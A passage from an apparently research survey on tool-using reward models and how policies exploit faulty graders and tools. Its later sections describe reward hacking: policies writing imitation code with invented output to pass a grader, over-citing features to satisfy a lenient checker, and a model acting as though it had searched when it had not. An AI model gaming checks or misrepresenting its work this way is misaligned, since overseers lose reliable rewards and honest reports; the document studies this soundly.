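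The apparent authority of the source also affects a judge's verdict. Brown and colleagues varied the wording of a note alleging certain types of error in an agent's work. Of the error types Sonnet 4.6 hadn't already flagged, it flagged 80% when the note was attributed to a domain expert, 54% when it was attributed to an automated checker, and 38% when it was attributed to another language-model judge. Changing "definitely" to "possibly" in the automated checker's note reduced the share from 62% to 22%.

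Explicit reliability scores had much less effect. Yang and colleagues attached a score to each false search result and told six models to take it into account. The models adopted 71.5% of the results scored 0.10 and 73.7% of those scored 0.95. A judge that discounted results in proportion to their reliability would have shown a much larger gap. Simple labels worked slightly better, with 70.3% adoption for "Low" and 74.9% for "High".

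How information reaches a model can matter more than any label attached to it. Six models adopted a wrong number 40.2% of the time when the code executor returned it, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied it in the prompt, presumably because they then did the calculation themselves. For search results, the channel made little difference. At least for calculations, models may rely more on a tool than on the person writing the prompt, which complicates the earlier guess that a false tool output has less influence than a false instruction.

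The last factor is whether the tool signals the fault, as with an error message, or silently returns a plausible wrong number. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of silent faults, using a calculator that returned wrong results for simple sums without warning. GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step, got 46% of the answers right. Adding a disclaimer that the tool could be wrong raised this to 81%, and raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 89%. Some errors were easier to spot than others, and GPT-4 coped well when the calculator reversed the sign of the answer.

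These figures may make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Sun and colleagues put the calculator's result in the prompt as text. In Yang and colleagues' tests, newer models almost never adopted false results presented this way. When the models called the code executor themselves, an instruction to verify suspicious results lowered adoption only from 40.2% to 30.4%. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* describes another recent test, ToolMaze, which gives agents alternative tools. The agents' recovery rate fell most when the fault came without an error signal.

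Ordinary software also has difficulty detecting silent faults. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested an automatic detector on faults modelled on real production incidents. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke rules about structured values, such as a missing field, but only 6 of 27 that changed the content of plausible text, as a stale web page would.

A judge's objection rate can overstate how many faults it notices. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into the work of a customer-support agent, including many hidden faults that left its final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the hidden faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from sound ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one,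 it flagged all of the hidden faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs. A judge that uses its own tools has the same limit. It can recognise a stale page only if its input includes something that reveals the page's age, such as a date, or if it already knows that the information is out of date.

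## Does training teach a reward model to discount unreliable tools?

Most of the models in those tests had no special training in how far to trust a tool. A judge trained on many tool outputs, along with the correct verdicts, could learn how often each tool is right and weigh its outputs accordingly. Whether it does depends on the training data.

### How much weight a tool deserves

Suppose a tool reports that an answer is either right or wrong, and its report is correct with probability $a$ in both cases. Let $p$ be the judge's belief that the answer is right before it uses the tool, and $p'$ its belief after the tool supports the answer. Bayes' rule gives

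$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The log-odds of an answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is zero for an even chance and grows as the answer becomes more likely. If a tool is right 90% of the time, its report in favor of the answer should raise the log-odds by $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. The increase should be about 0.85 for a tool that is right 70% of the time and zero for one that is no better than a coin toss. A report against the answer should lower the log-odds by the same amount.

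In the Velmora example, a judge that remembers Tomas Berg as mayor might give the answer 54 a 20% chance of being right. If a search then supports 54 and the search tool is right 90% of the time, the chance rises to 69% and the judge should accept the answer. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, the chance rises to 37% and the judge should still reject it. In general, when the tool and the judge's memory disagree, the judge should side with whichever is more reliable.

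With some tools, one result is stronger evidence than the other. In an earlier example about an obscure fact, a search found support for 30% of true answers and 5% of false ones. Finding support should shift the log-odds that an answer is true by $\log(0.30/0.05)$, or about 1.8, but finding nothing should shift them by only −0.3. A judge that gave both results the same weight would reject too many true answers.

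### What the training data must contain

Reward models often learn from pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better. If $r_w$ is the score of the better answer and $r_l$ that of the worse one, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This loss treats the difference between the two scores as the log-odds that the first answer is better. It is lowest when those odds match how often such answers are better in the training data. So a reward model can, in principle, learn to shift its scores by 2.2 for one tool and 0.85 for another.

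A reward model can learn to discount an unreliable tool only if faulty outputs appear in its training data. Suppose the tool is right 99% of the time in training but only 80% of the time in use. The reward model has learned to shift its log-odds by 4.6, but the right shift is now 1.4. If it starts with no opinion, it will be 99% confident in verdicts that are right only 80% of the time. It also loses accuracy when its memory is good. If its memory gives an answer a 95% chance of being right and the tool contradicts that answer, the correct shift lowers the chance to 83%, but the learned shift lowers it to 16%, so the reward model rejects an answer that is probably right.

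The labels also have to come from a source other than the tool. If a weather service supplies both the tool output and the label, following the service always matches the label in training, even if the service is wrong on about a third of days.

Finally, the judge's input has to contain a clue to how reliable the output is, such as the tool's name, the date on a page or a conflict with another source. Without one, a judge that sees equal numbers of outputs from a tool that is right 90% of the time and a tool that is right 70% of the time can learn only their average reliability, 80%. It will trust the first tool too little and the second too much.

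Reinforcement learning usually gives the judge less information than the pairwise loss, because a right verdict earns the same reward whether the judge was nearly certain or guessing. The judge can still learn when to overrule a tool, but this reward doesn't train it to get its confidence right.

### Themis and its tools

Themis, an early tool-using reward model that Li and colleagues published in 2023, learned from examples of tool use and labelled pairs of answers, the two kinds of signal that a judge needs. It decides whether it needs a tool, writes the call, receives the output, reasons about the evidence in text, and produces a score. Its training combines the pairwise loss above with next-word prediction on the tool calls, outputs and reasoning.

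The researchers built a dataset called TARA for this, with 13,604 training pairs and 1,469 test pairs. It covers seven tools and includes questions that need both the calendar and the weather tool. GPT-4 wrote most of the wrong answers, the tool calls and the reasoning. The table compares Themis with a reward model without tools, built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model. Both trained on all the tools together. The figures are the percentage of test pairs in which the model scored the better answer higher.

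| Tool | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Calculator | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Weather | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Code interpreter | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Translator | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia search | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google search | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Calendar and weather | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| All test pairs | 75.6 | 93.3 |

Translation questions account for about two thirds of the overall gain of 17.7 percentage points. On those questions, the model without tools preferred the wrong answer twice as often as the right one. Without the translation questions, the gain would be about 7.5 points.

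Themis did worse than the model without tools on Google search, where discounting would probably help most. The labels for these comparisons came from an existing set of preferences between answers to open-ended questions, so the search results did not determine which answer was right. A reward model that had learned how much weight to give Google results should have done at least as well as one that never saw them. But the test set had only 134 such pairs, and Themis got ten fewer right, so chance may explain part of the drop. When the models were trained on the Google data alone, Themis outperformed the model without tools, 76.1% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the decline in mixed training to the variety of sources and overlapping subjects.

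Themis also served as the reward model for training a policy. On 200 test prompts, human raters preferred this policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model in all four areas tested. The rewards were evidently useful overall, but the comparison doesn't show how often a tool fault led to a wrong reward.

### From "Sunny" to "Raining"

To check whether Themis used its tools' outputs, Li and colleagues altered the outputs in cases that Themis had judged correctly. One question was about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023. The tool had returned "Sunny", which was also the better answer. They changed the output to "Raining" and then counted "Sunny" as the wrong answer. They report that accuracy fell only marginally, but don't give a figure or the number of cases.

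They took this as a strength, and it does show that tool outputs affected Themis's verdicts. But a judge that relied completely on a broken weather service would pass the same test. To detect discounting, they would have needed to vary the tool's reliability and check whether the verdicts changed less often when the tool was unreliable.

Themis may even have followed the altered outputs against other evidence. The model without tools couldn't look up the weather but still picked the right answer 83.5% of the time, so it must have relied on other clues, perhaps which values were plausible for a city or how the wrong answers had been produced. Themis had the same clues, and they would usually have favoured the original answer.

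The training data did little to teach Themis to discount unreliable tools. Li and colleagues removed examples with parsing errors in the tool's results, badly formatted calls, or more than three steps. They also deleted 1% of tool outputs at random during training to prepare Themis for services that return nothing. This could teach it to manage without an output, but not to discount a wrong output that looks normal.

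The weather labels also came from the weather tool. The researchers took the right answer from the tool and altered it to make the wrong one, so the tool's output always counted as correct in training and testing. The perfect score on weather shows that Themis learned to match answers to the tool's output, and it would have been just as high if the tool had been wrong about New York.

### TIR-Judge and failed code

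Later judges got more of their labels from sources other than their tools, but their training still didn't reward them for doubting an output. TIR-Judge, the judge with a Python interpreter built by Xu and colleagues, learns by reinforcement learning from about 26,000 examples. Most labels come from human preferences or from comparing answers with known solutions. Its reward is

$$R = R_c \times (0.1 + 0.9\,T)$$

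where $R_c$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $T$ is 1 if all the code ran without errors, the judge made no more than three calls, and the output had the right format. If any of these conditions fails, $T$ is 0. A right verdict after a crash therefore earns a tenth of the full reward.

This can discourage the judge from recovering after a crash. Suppose the judge makes eight attempts at the same judgement. Two reach the right verdict with clean code, two reach it after fixing a crash, and four reach the wrong verdict. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 and four zeros, with a mean of 0.275 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The clean attempts each get an advantage of +1.72, but the recoveries each get −0.42, so training makes both recoveries and wrong verdicts less likely. A recovery gets a positive advantage only when few or none of the other attempts in the group are clean. For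 example, if four attempts recover and four are wrong, each recovery gets +1.

One version of TIR-Judge also trains on its own past judgements between rounds of reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues keep only the judgements with a correct verdict and no interpreter errors, so this data contains no examples of the model recovering from such an error.

These choices make sense if the aim is better code, and they worked. Syntax errors fell from 4.95% in the untrained 8-billion-parameter model to 1.20% in the version trained on its own judgements. On a test of whether answers follow instructions, giving the untrained model an interpreter lowered its accuracy from 61.3% to 52.5%, but the trained judge reached 68.9%.

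TIR-Judge may also have learned some caution about silent faults, where its code ran cleanly but computed the wrong thing. These faults often led to wrong verdicts, which earned no reward, so checking surprising results could earn it more. But none of the experiments altered the interpreter's output, so we can't tell whether the judge learned to discount bad results or just to produce fewer of them.

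Xu and colleagues built in one crude kind of discounting. On questions about safety and general helpfulness, the judge gets the full reward only if it uses no tool. The researchers decided in advance where the tool wasn't worth using, so the judge didn't have to learn this from the tool's mistakes.

### OpenRM and imperfect searches

OpenRM probably had more opportunity to learn to discount unreliable results, because its searches could return irrelevant ones during training. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained it to compare two long answers using searches of Wikipedia and scientific papers. OpenRM's instructions warn that retrieval is "commonly imperfect". It is told to try a different query if a search finds nothing useful, and to give a verdict anyway after two failures.

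A language model writes a question about a document, then answers it once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document is labeled as better, so the labels don't come directly from the search results. If a search returns an irrelevant page and OpenRM relies on it, the verdict may be wrong and receive no reward. Training could therefore teach OpenRM to ignore such pages.

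Training is less likely to teach OpenRM to ignore stale search results. The Wikipedia search uses a copy from 2018. If the documents behind the questions are equally old, an outdated fact will appear in both the search results and the preferred answer, and training will reward OpenRM for relying on it.

OpenRM chose the better answer in 91.3% of test pairs from the same three subject areas as its training data, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o with search tools. Some of these pairs may not have required a search. In an example from the paper, one answer opens with a remark that the "provided information" doesn't discuss the topic, which suggests that its writer lacked the document. Such clues can't easily explain OpenRM's whole lead, because RM-R1, a judge without tools, reached 68.0% after training on the same data. On two outside benchmarks, OpenRM averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for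 the best competing judge without tools.

How often OpenRM searched depended heavily on the reward. The judge receives 1 for a right verdict, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it also used the right search tool. When Hu, Shi and colleagues removed the bonus, the judge largely stopped searching and became less accurate. When they gave the bonus even for wrong verdicts, it searched too much. Neither change affected how reliable the searches were, so the amount of searching isn't a good measure of how much the judge has learned to rely on the results.

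In training, OpenRM receives a bonus for choosing the right search tool, but not for discounting unreliable results. Hu, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that OpenRM depends on the reliability of its tools, though they didn't test it with false search results.

### Fixed weights without training

A designer can also set the weights by hand. RewardAgent, which Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built from existing models without training it to use tools, adds the score from an ordinary reward model to scores from separate checks:

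$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $a_i$ is the result of a check on answer $y$ to question $x$. One check looks for factual errors, and another writes and runs code to see whether the answer follows instructions such as a length limit. All the weights in the formula are 1, so a factual check based on a poor search counts as much as one based on a good search, although the model that reads the evidence can still discount poor evidence.

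The factual check can use either Google or the language model's own memory. Across three benchmarks, switching from memory to Google lowered the overall score from 72.5% to 70.3% for the version built on GPT-4o mini and from 63.2% to 62.5% for the one built on Llama 3. Peng and colleagues suggest that noisy or irrelevant search results may explain the drop. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge questions, the switch lowered the GPT-4o mini version's score by 7.5 points but raised the Llama 3 version's by 2.3, perhaps because Llama 3, the weaker model, has a less accurate memory.

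If RewardAgent's checking code crashes, the system sends the code and the error message back to the language model for repair. This step can't catch code that runs but checks the wrong thing. Peng and colleagues didn't test the system with deliberately false search results or code outputs, and they leave question-dependent weights to future work.

### Training with noise in the input

More direct evidence on training comes from models that solve tasks instead of judging answers. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, which adds distracting text to questions from 11 datasets. The text is a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Average scores fell by 8% to 81% of their original value, depending on the model and the type of noise. Giving a model tools and a multi-step workflow improved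 its results on clean questions but worsened them on noisy ones.

The researchers then trained three models on a separate dataset that included noise, using two different rewards. One depended only on the final answer. The other, called the rationale-aware reward, also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful part of its input while it reasoned. A separate model compared the copied text with the known useful passage. The table shows average scores with the passages that resembled the question.

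| Model | Before training | Final answer only | With evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Across all three types of noise, training on final answers alone raised the average in eight of nine cases, though some gains were very small. Adding the evidence reward gave a better average in all nine. Lee and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer does little to teach filtering, because a model gets the same reward whether it found the evidence or remembered the answer.

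Some of these gains may come from better reasoning rather than resistance to noise, since the researchers report that the evidence reward also improved results on clean questions. The distractors were also mostly irrelevant text, which a model can safely ignore. Discounting an unreliable tool is harder because the judge has to give some weight to a source that is often right. To apply the same reward to a judge, a trainer would need to know which tool outputs were sound in each training example.

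*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with five kinds of tool noise: failed calls, incomplete results, false results, misleading content and irrelevant extra text. It also added noise to users' instructions. Across 24 models, noise of both types lowered accuracy by an average of 20.8%. Failed calls were the most damaging tool fault. This may not be true for judges, because a judge can still give a verdict when a call fails, while an agent may be unable to finish its task.

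Wang and colleagues suspect that clean training data is part of the problem. They report that reasoning models are generally less robust than others because they treat noise as meaningful and build explanations around it. Their results only partly support this. With tool noise, reasoning models lost about 22% of their accuracy on search questions, compared with 18% for the others. But they lost less than the others on both sets of interactive tasks, about 31% compared with 38% on one and 21% compared with 26% on the other. No model in the study trained on noisy data, so the suspicion about clean data remains untested, and the researchers list such training as future work.

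### How to measure discounting in a trained judge

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one judge with tools whose fault rates they control. For example, one search tool could be right 90% of the time and another 70%. People would check the labels independently. One copy would train with these faults and another with clean outputs only, both with the tools' names visible. A third would train with the faults but without the names.

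To measure how much weight a judge gives each tool, researchers would run the judge without tools and sort the questions by how reliable its memory is. They would then show it tool outputs that contradict its memory and find how reliable its memory must be before it overrules the tool. That reliability, expressed as log-odds, is the weight the judge gives the tool. A judge with the right weights should overrule a tool only when its memory is more reliable than the tool, which means above 70% for the 70% tool and above 90% for the 90% tool.

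| What the judge has learned | Overrules the 90% tool when memory is above | Overrules the 70% tool when memory is above |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools are right 99% of the time | 99% (weight 4.6) | 99% (weight 4.6) |
| The tools are right 80% of the time on average | 80% (weight 1.4) | 80% (weight 1.4) |
| How reliable each tool is | 90% (weight 2.2) | 70% (weight 0.85) |

This method also works for judges that give only a verdict, with no stated confidence. With 200 conflicts at each level of memory reliability, researchers could estimate to within about 7 percentage points how often the judge follows the tool. They would need to measure the reliability of its memory again after training, since training could change that too.

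Swapping the tools' names after training would show whether the judge had learned to rely on the names or on something in the outputs, such as dates. A judge that relied on the names would now discount the better tool, while the swap would make little difference to one that relied on the outputs. Testing the judge on a new kind of fault, such as stale pages if it had seen only random false results, would show whether the discounting generalises. Researchers would also have to check the judge's accuracy when the tools are right, because a judge that ignored every tool would never be misled by a fault but would lose the benefit of searching.

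## How can a policy gain from systematic tool errors?

A policy can learn to exploit a tool error without any sign that it knows about the error. Its answers to a question vary in wording, length and content, and some of these differences affect the scores they get when a tool is faulty. If the judge accepts answers with a certain feature more often, training makes that feature more common, whether or not it improves the answers.

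How strongly training favours the feature depends on how common it is and how much extra reward it earns. In a large group, let $x$ be the share of answers with the feature, $R_1$ their average reward, $R_0$ the average reward of the other answers, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the rewards. Adding up the advantages of the answers with the feature and dividing by the size of the group gives

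$$\text{push} = \frac{x(1-x)(R_1 - R_0)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of answers and tends to bring up misleading search results, so that the judge accepts 80% of the answers that contain it and 30% of the rest. Answers with the phrase then have an average advantage of +0.94, and those without it average −0.10. If each update raises the odds of the phrase by a tenth, it will appear in half of all answers after about 23 updates and in 90% after about 46. By then the judge accepts 75% of answers, up from 35%. The acceptance rate in the training log would rise steadily even if the policy got no more answers right than before.

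The push is zero when either none or all of the answers have the feature, because the fault then doesn't raise any answer's reward relative to the others. In the Velmora example, the feature is the outdated answer, 61, which a policy with an outdated memory will often give from the start.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this selection in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these exactly, so the researchers could add an error of their choice to the grader and still track the policy's true accuracy. The table shows the percentage of right answers on new sums after training.

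| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
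| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The researchers say that random errors delay learning but lead to a similar final result. That fits Qwen, but OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false rejects did little lasting damage because the policies learned to avoid the notation that triggered them. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector, and both went on to improve at the sums.

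Systematic false accepts were much worse. With the 10% tolerance, the grader was accepting nearly every answer by about step 50, so rewards within each group stopped differing and progress stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. With "python", accuracy collapsed as the policy began to write imitation code followed by an invented output. The grader gave these answers full marks, so training pushed the policy away from careful arithmetic.

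"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A policy can open with "Certainly" and then solve the sum properly. To measure this, the researchers define a trigger's conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain the trigger $t$, and let $A^*_i$ be the advantage that answer $i$ would receive from a perfect grader. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

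A positive value means answers with the trigger are right more often than average. Egashira and colleagues tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run each. Four of them illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
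| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that accompanied good answers led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. Phrases that accompanied bad answers led to a collapse if they were common at the start, but did little harm if they were rare. Gupta and Joshi summarise this as the loss following the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Both factors clearly matter, but a simple product doesn't fit these four cases, because it is largest for "to the result", while "reason step by" caused the worst damage.

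The push formula doesn't explain everything either. It predicts that "let me verify" would spread, since every answer containing it earned full marks, but the policy stopped using it. Perhaps training reinforced the usual way of solving the sums so quickly that it displaced a rare phrase tied to a different approach.

A grader's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict how the policy turns out. Halving the 10% tolerance by accepting only errors in one direction reduced the grader's initial mistakes but led to worse policies, probably because training now pushed them to overshoot or undershoot. The effect of an error also depends on the policy's existing habits. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", so the grader's error involving that word didn't harm it.

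Tool faults are often intermittent, and a trigger that worked only some of the time did less damage. When "python" brought a false accept 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the error and learned almost normally. A likely reason is that solving the sums soon brought more reward, since a policy that gets 85% of them right is rewarded more often than one that uses the trigger and passes half the time. If this carries over to search, a stale page that turns up in half of all searches is much less dangerous than one that always comes first.

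### How much random error can training tolerate?

Experiments with purely random errors are more reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to write short Python programs while the trainer reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score without errors, and with 30% it was about two points lower. The score dropped substantially only at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the 95% interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

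Reversing a group's results turns each advantage into its negative, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average signal is 60% as strong but still points the right way. That depends on errors being drawn afresh each time a question comes up, as they were in the experiments. According to the paper, the experiments don't model persistent blind spots. A stale page would reverse the results for the same questions every time.

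The paper also includes two runs in which language models judged code by predicting test results without running it. These judges' errors aren't random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704, which fell to 0.652 by the end of training while the scores the judge gave kept rising. That looks like the policy was exploiting the judge, but there was only one run per judge, and the paper doesn't identify what the policy was exploiting.

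Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that an error's structure matters more than its rate. This resolves much of the apparent conflict between studies that find imperfect rewards harmless and studies that find them destructive. Their examples also show that a policy doesn't always exploit an available false accept. In Zhang's training runs, weak tests for short Python programs inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely moved. In runs by Zhao and colleagues, a judge favored a certain stock opening, and 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to that opening alone. The policy could easily produce the opening, whereas the weak tests apparently couldn't be passed by repeating anything so simple.

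The evidence has a narrow base, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

### An exact test of lenient checkers

Researchers usually can't tell how far a flawed reward has drifted from the truth during training, because they have no perfect score to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the perfect score. The task is to explain why a gate allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. A gate is an ordered list of rules about ten features of the action, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's level of authorisation. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all.

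A set of features is sufficient if the gate's decision stays the same however the other features change. It is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. For example, if the first rule blocks emails to outside domains, then the tool and the domain together are a minimal sufficient set for blocking such an email. The exact checker finds every minimal set and scores an explanation by the features it cites. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set, and recall $R$ is the largest share of any one minimal set that the explanation covers. The score is

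$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

The researchers then built seven kinds of degraded checker, each with one realistic flaw. Before any training, they measured each checker's selection error on prepared explanations that were accurate, padded with irrelevant features, or wrong. Selection error is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores. A tie counts as half an error, so a checker that can't tell good explanations from bad ones has a selection error of about 0.5.

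Next they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each checker, while the exact checker scored every answer in the background. The model's true score started at 0.731 on gates it never trained on. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Checker | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
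| Outcome-only | ignores the cited features | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | no penalty for extra features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | measures recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| 5% noise | misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
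| Coarse | confuses certain related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale rules | lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | a model extracts the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The policy exploited the sufficiency checker most clearly. This checker tests only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so a policy can pass safely by citing nearly all of them. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One late explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, for a true $F_1$ of 0.55, but it would pass the sufficiency checker. At the end of the first run, the checker's average score on the test gates was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

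Random noise of 15% did about as much damage, with a final true score of 0.678 in the first run. This percentage measures something different from the 15% or 20% noise that training tolerated in the earlier finding. Each explanation involves ten features, so misreading 15% of the features affects $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%, of explanations. Noise is easier to notice, though, because the noisy checker reported a score lower than the true one. A trainer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency checker reported near-perfect results.

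The stale checker did no measurable harm. It badly underestimated the policy, reporting 0.619 and 0.458 during training while the true scores reached 0.875 and 0.840. But it mostly ranked explanations correctly, and group-relative training depends mainly on the ranking. If a checker subtracts 0.3 from every score in a group, for example, the advantages don't change.

This doesn't mean that stale information is generally harmless, because the missing rule changed at most about 10% of the gate's decisions and explanations could still earn partial credit. Velmora's old website, by contrast, reverses the order of the answers, placing 61 above 54. A stale source's age matters less than whether it ranks wrong answers above right ones.

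The outcome-only checker had the worst selection error but wasn't the most damaging. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward and taught the policy nothing. To account for this, Arunkumar and colleagues multiply the selection error $s$ by the share $u$ of steps that carry any signal:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Damage here is the true score lost compared with training on the exact checker. The best fit for $\beta$ was 1.81 for lenient checkers, which score explanations too highly on average, and 0.77 for strict ones. A lenient checker did more damage for the same selection error because the policy could learn to produce the explanations it overscored, while a strict checker mostly failed to reward good answers.

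The exact numbers deserve little weight because the researchers fitted the formula after the 13 runs it describes. They repeated the experiment with different software, a second model family and other changes. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score relative to the exact checker in all ten repeat runs, and the drop was clearly distinguishable from zero in seven. But the drop was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain why it was smaller. In the repeats, $\beta$ was 0.57 for lenient checkers and 0.18 for strict ones. All the models had about 4 billion parameters, and all the successful training used one kind of task.

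The over-citing policy still cited nearly everything when tested on rules from real software, which it hadn't seen before. It nevertheless had the highest overall $F_1$ of any policy tested, because citing extra features happened to do little harm to the score on real decisions. Its low precision was visible only when precision was reported separately.

### What this suggests for search and code tools

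None of these experiments used a judge with a search engine or a code interpreter, so applying them to tools involves some inference.

A judge that accepts any claim its search doesn't contradict will reward made-up details that no page mentions. Training with such a judge might therefore shift a policy's mistakes from claims that search can refute to claims that it can't.

Chen and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward of this kind, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, but their policy doesn't seem to have shifted toward inventing details that no page mentions. Their evaluation was stricter than their reward, because it counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it. Invented details should therefore have raised the share of unsupported claims, but that share fell by more than a third.

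The result may be more favorable than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers discarded any training question for which they found fewer than three documents. That removed many of the obscure topics on which a policy would get the most reward by making things up.

The policy found other ways to earn this reward. It wrote very short answers, which contain little to contradict, when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was too weak. On short factual questions, it learned to say "I don't know", which also passes, and on one set it declined to answer 55% of the time. The share of wrong answers on that set fell from 71% to 27%, while the share of right ones fell from about 20% to 18%, so most users would probably welcome this change. With a related reward, based on the percentage of claims that no page contradicted, the policy drifted towards statements that were true but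 less relevant to the question.

Suppose instead that a crashed check counts as a pass. If the check crashes with probability $c$ and is otherwise perfect, and the answer is right with probability $a$, the average reward is $c + (1-c)a$. An ordinary approach might crash the check 2% of the time, while a heavier one crashes it 30% of the time and is right only a quarter as often. The heavier approach then earns a higher average reward whenever the ordinary one is right less than about 35% of the time.

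| Question | Ordinary approach | Heavier approach |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (ordinary approach right 20% of the time) | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Easier (ordinary approach right 60% of the time) | 0.61 | 0.41 |

Training would favour the worse approach on the hard question because it crashes the checker more often, whereas honest work earns more reward on the easier one. Gupta and Joshi likewise observed that policies exploit a modifiable checker most readily when legitimate reward is scarce. This difference also suggests that a crash rate measured on easy questions would understate the danger.

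Some designers already prevent a policy from earning reward when its work can't be graded properly. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives a score of zero if the program doesn't build, if fewer tests run than expected or if grading takes too long. These rules also increase false rejects, where a correct program scores zero.

False rejects can also teach a policy unwanted behavior. Egashira and colleagues' policies avoided the notation that the grader rejected, which did little harm because they could write the same number another way. Rewording doesn't help with an obscure fact that search rarely confirms, so a policy may learn to leave the fact out.

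Suppose an answer makes ten well-documented claims and three obscure ones, all true. If the search confirms 95% of the documented claims and 30% of the obscure ones, and the reward is the average, the answer earns 0.80. Without the obscure claims it would earn 0.95, so training would favour the less informative answer. No experiment here isolates this effect, but it may have contributed to the drop in one answer-quality score from 54.7 to 42.2 under Chen and colleagues' averaged reward.

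### Cases from practice

Several developers have reported exploitation in systems built for actual use, though mostly in systems related to tool-using reward models. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports judge hacking of the verifier for its agent benchmark. The final version of the verifier reached 99% precision on hand-labelled runs.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that a bug had rewarded superficial use of a web tool during training. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. Because the reward went to a visible sign of research, that sign became common even when the model hadn't done the research. Selection works the same way when a false search result reaches a judge.

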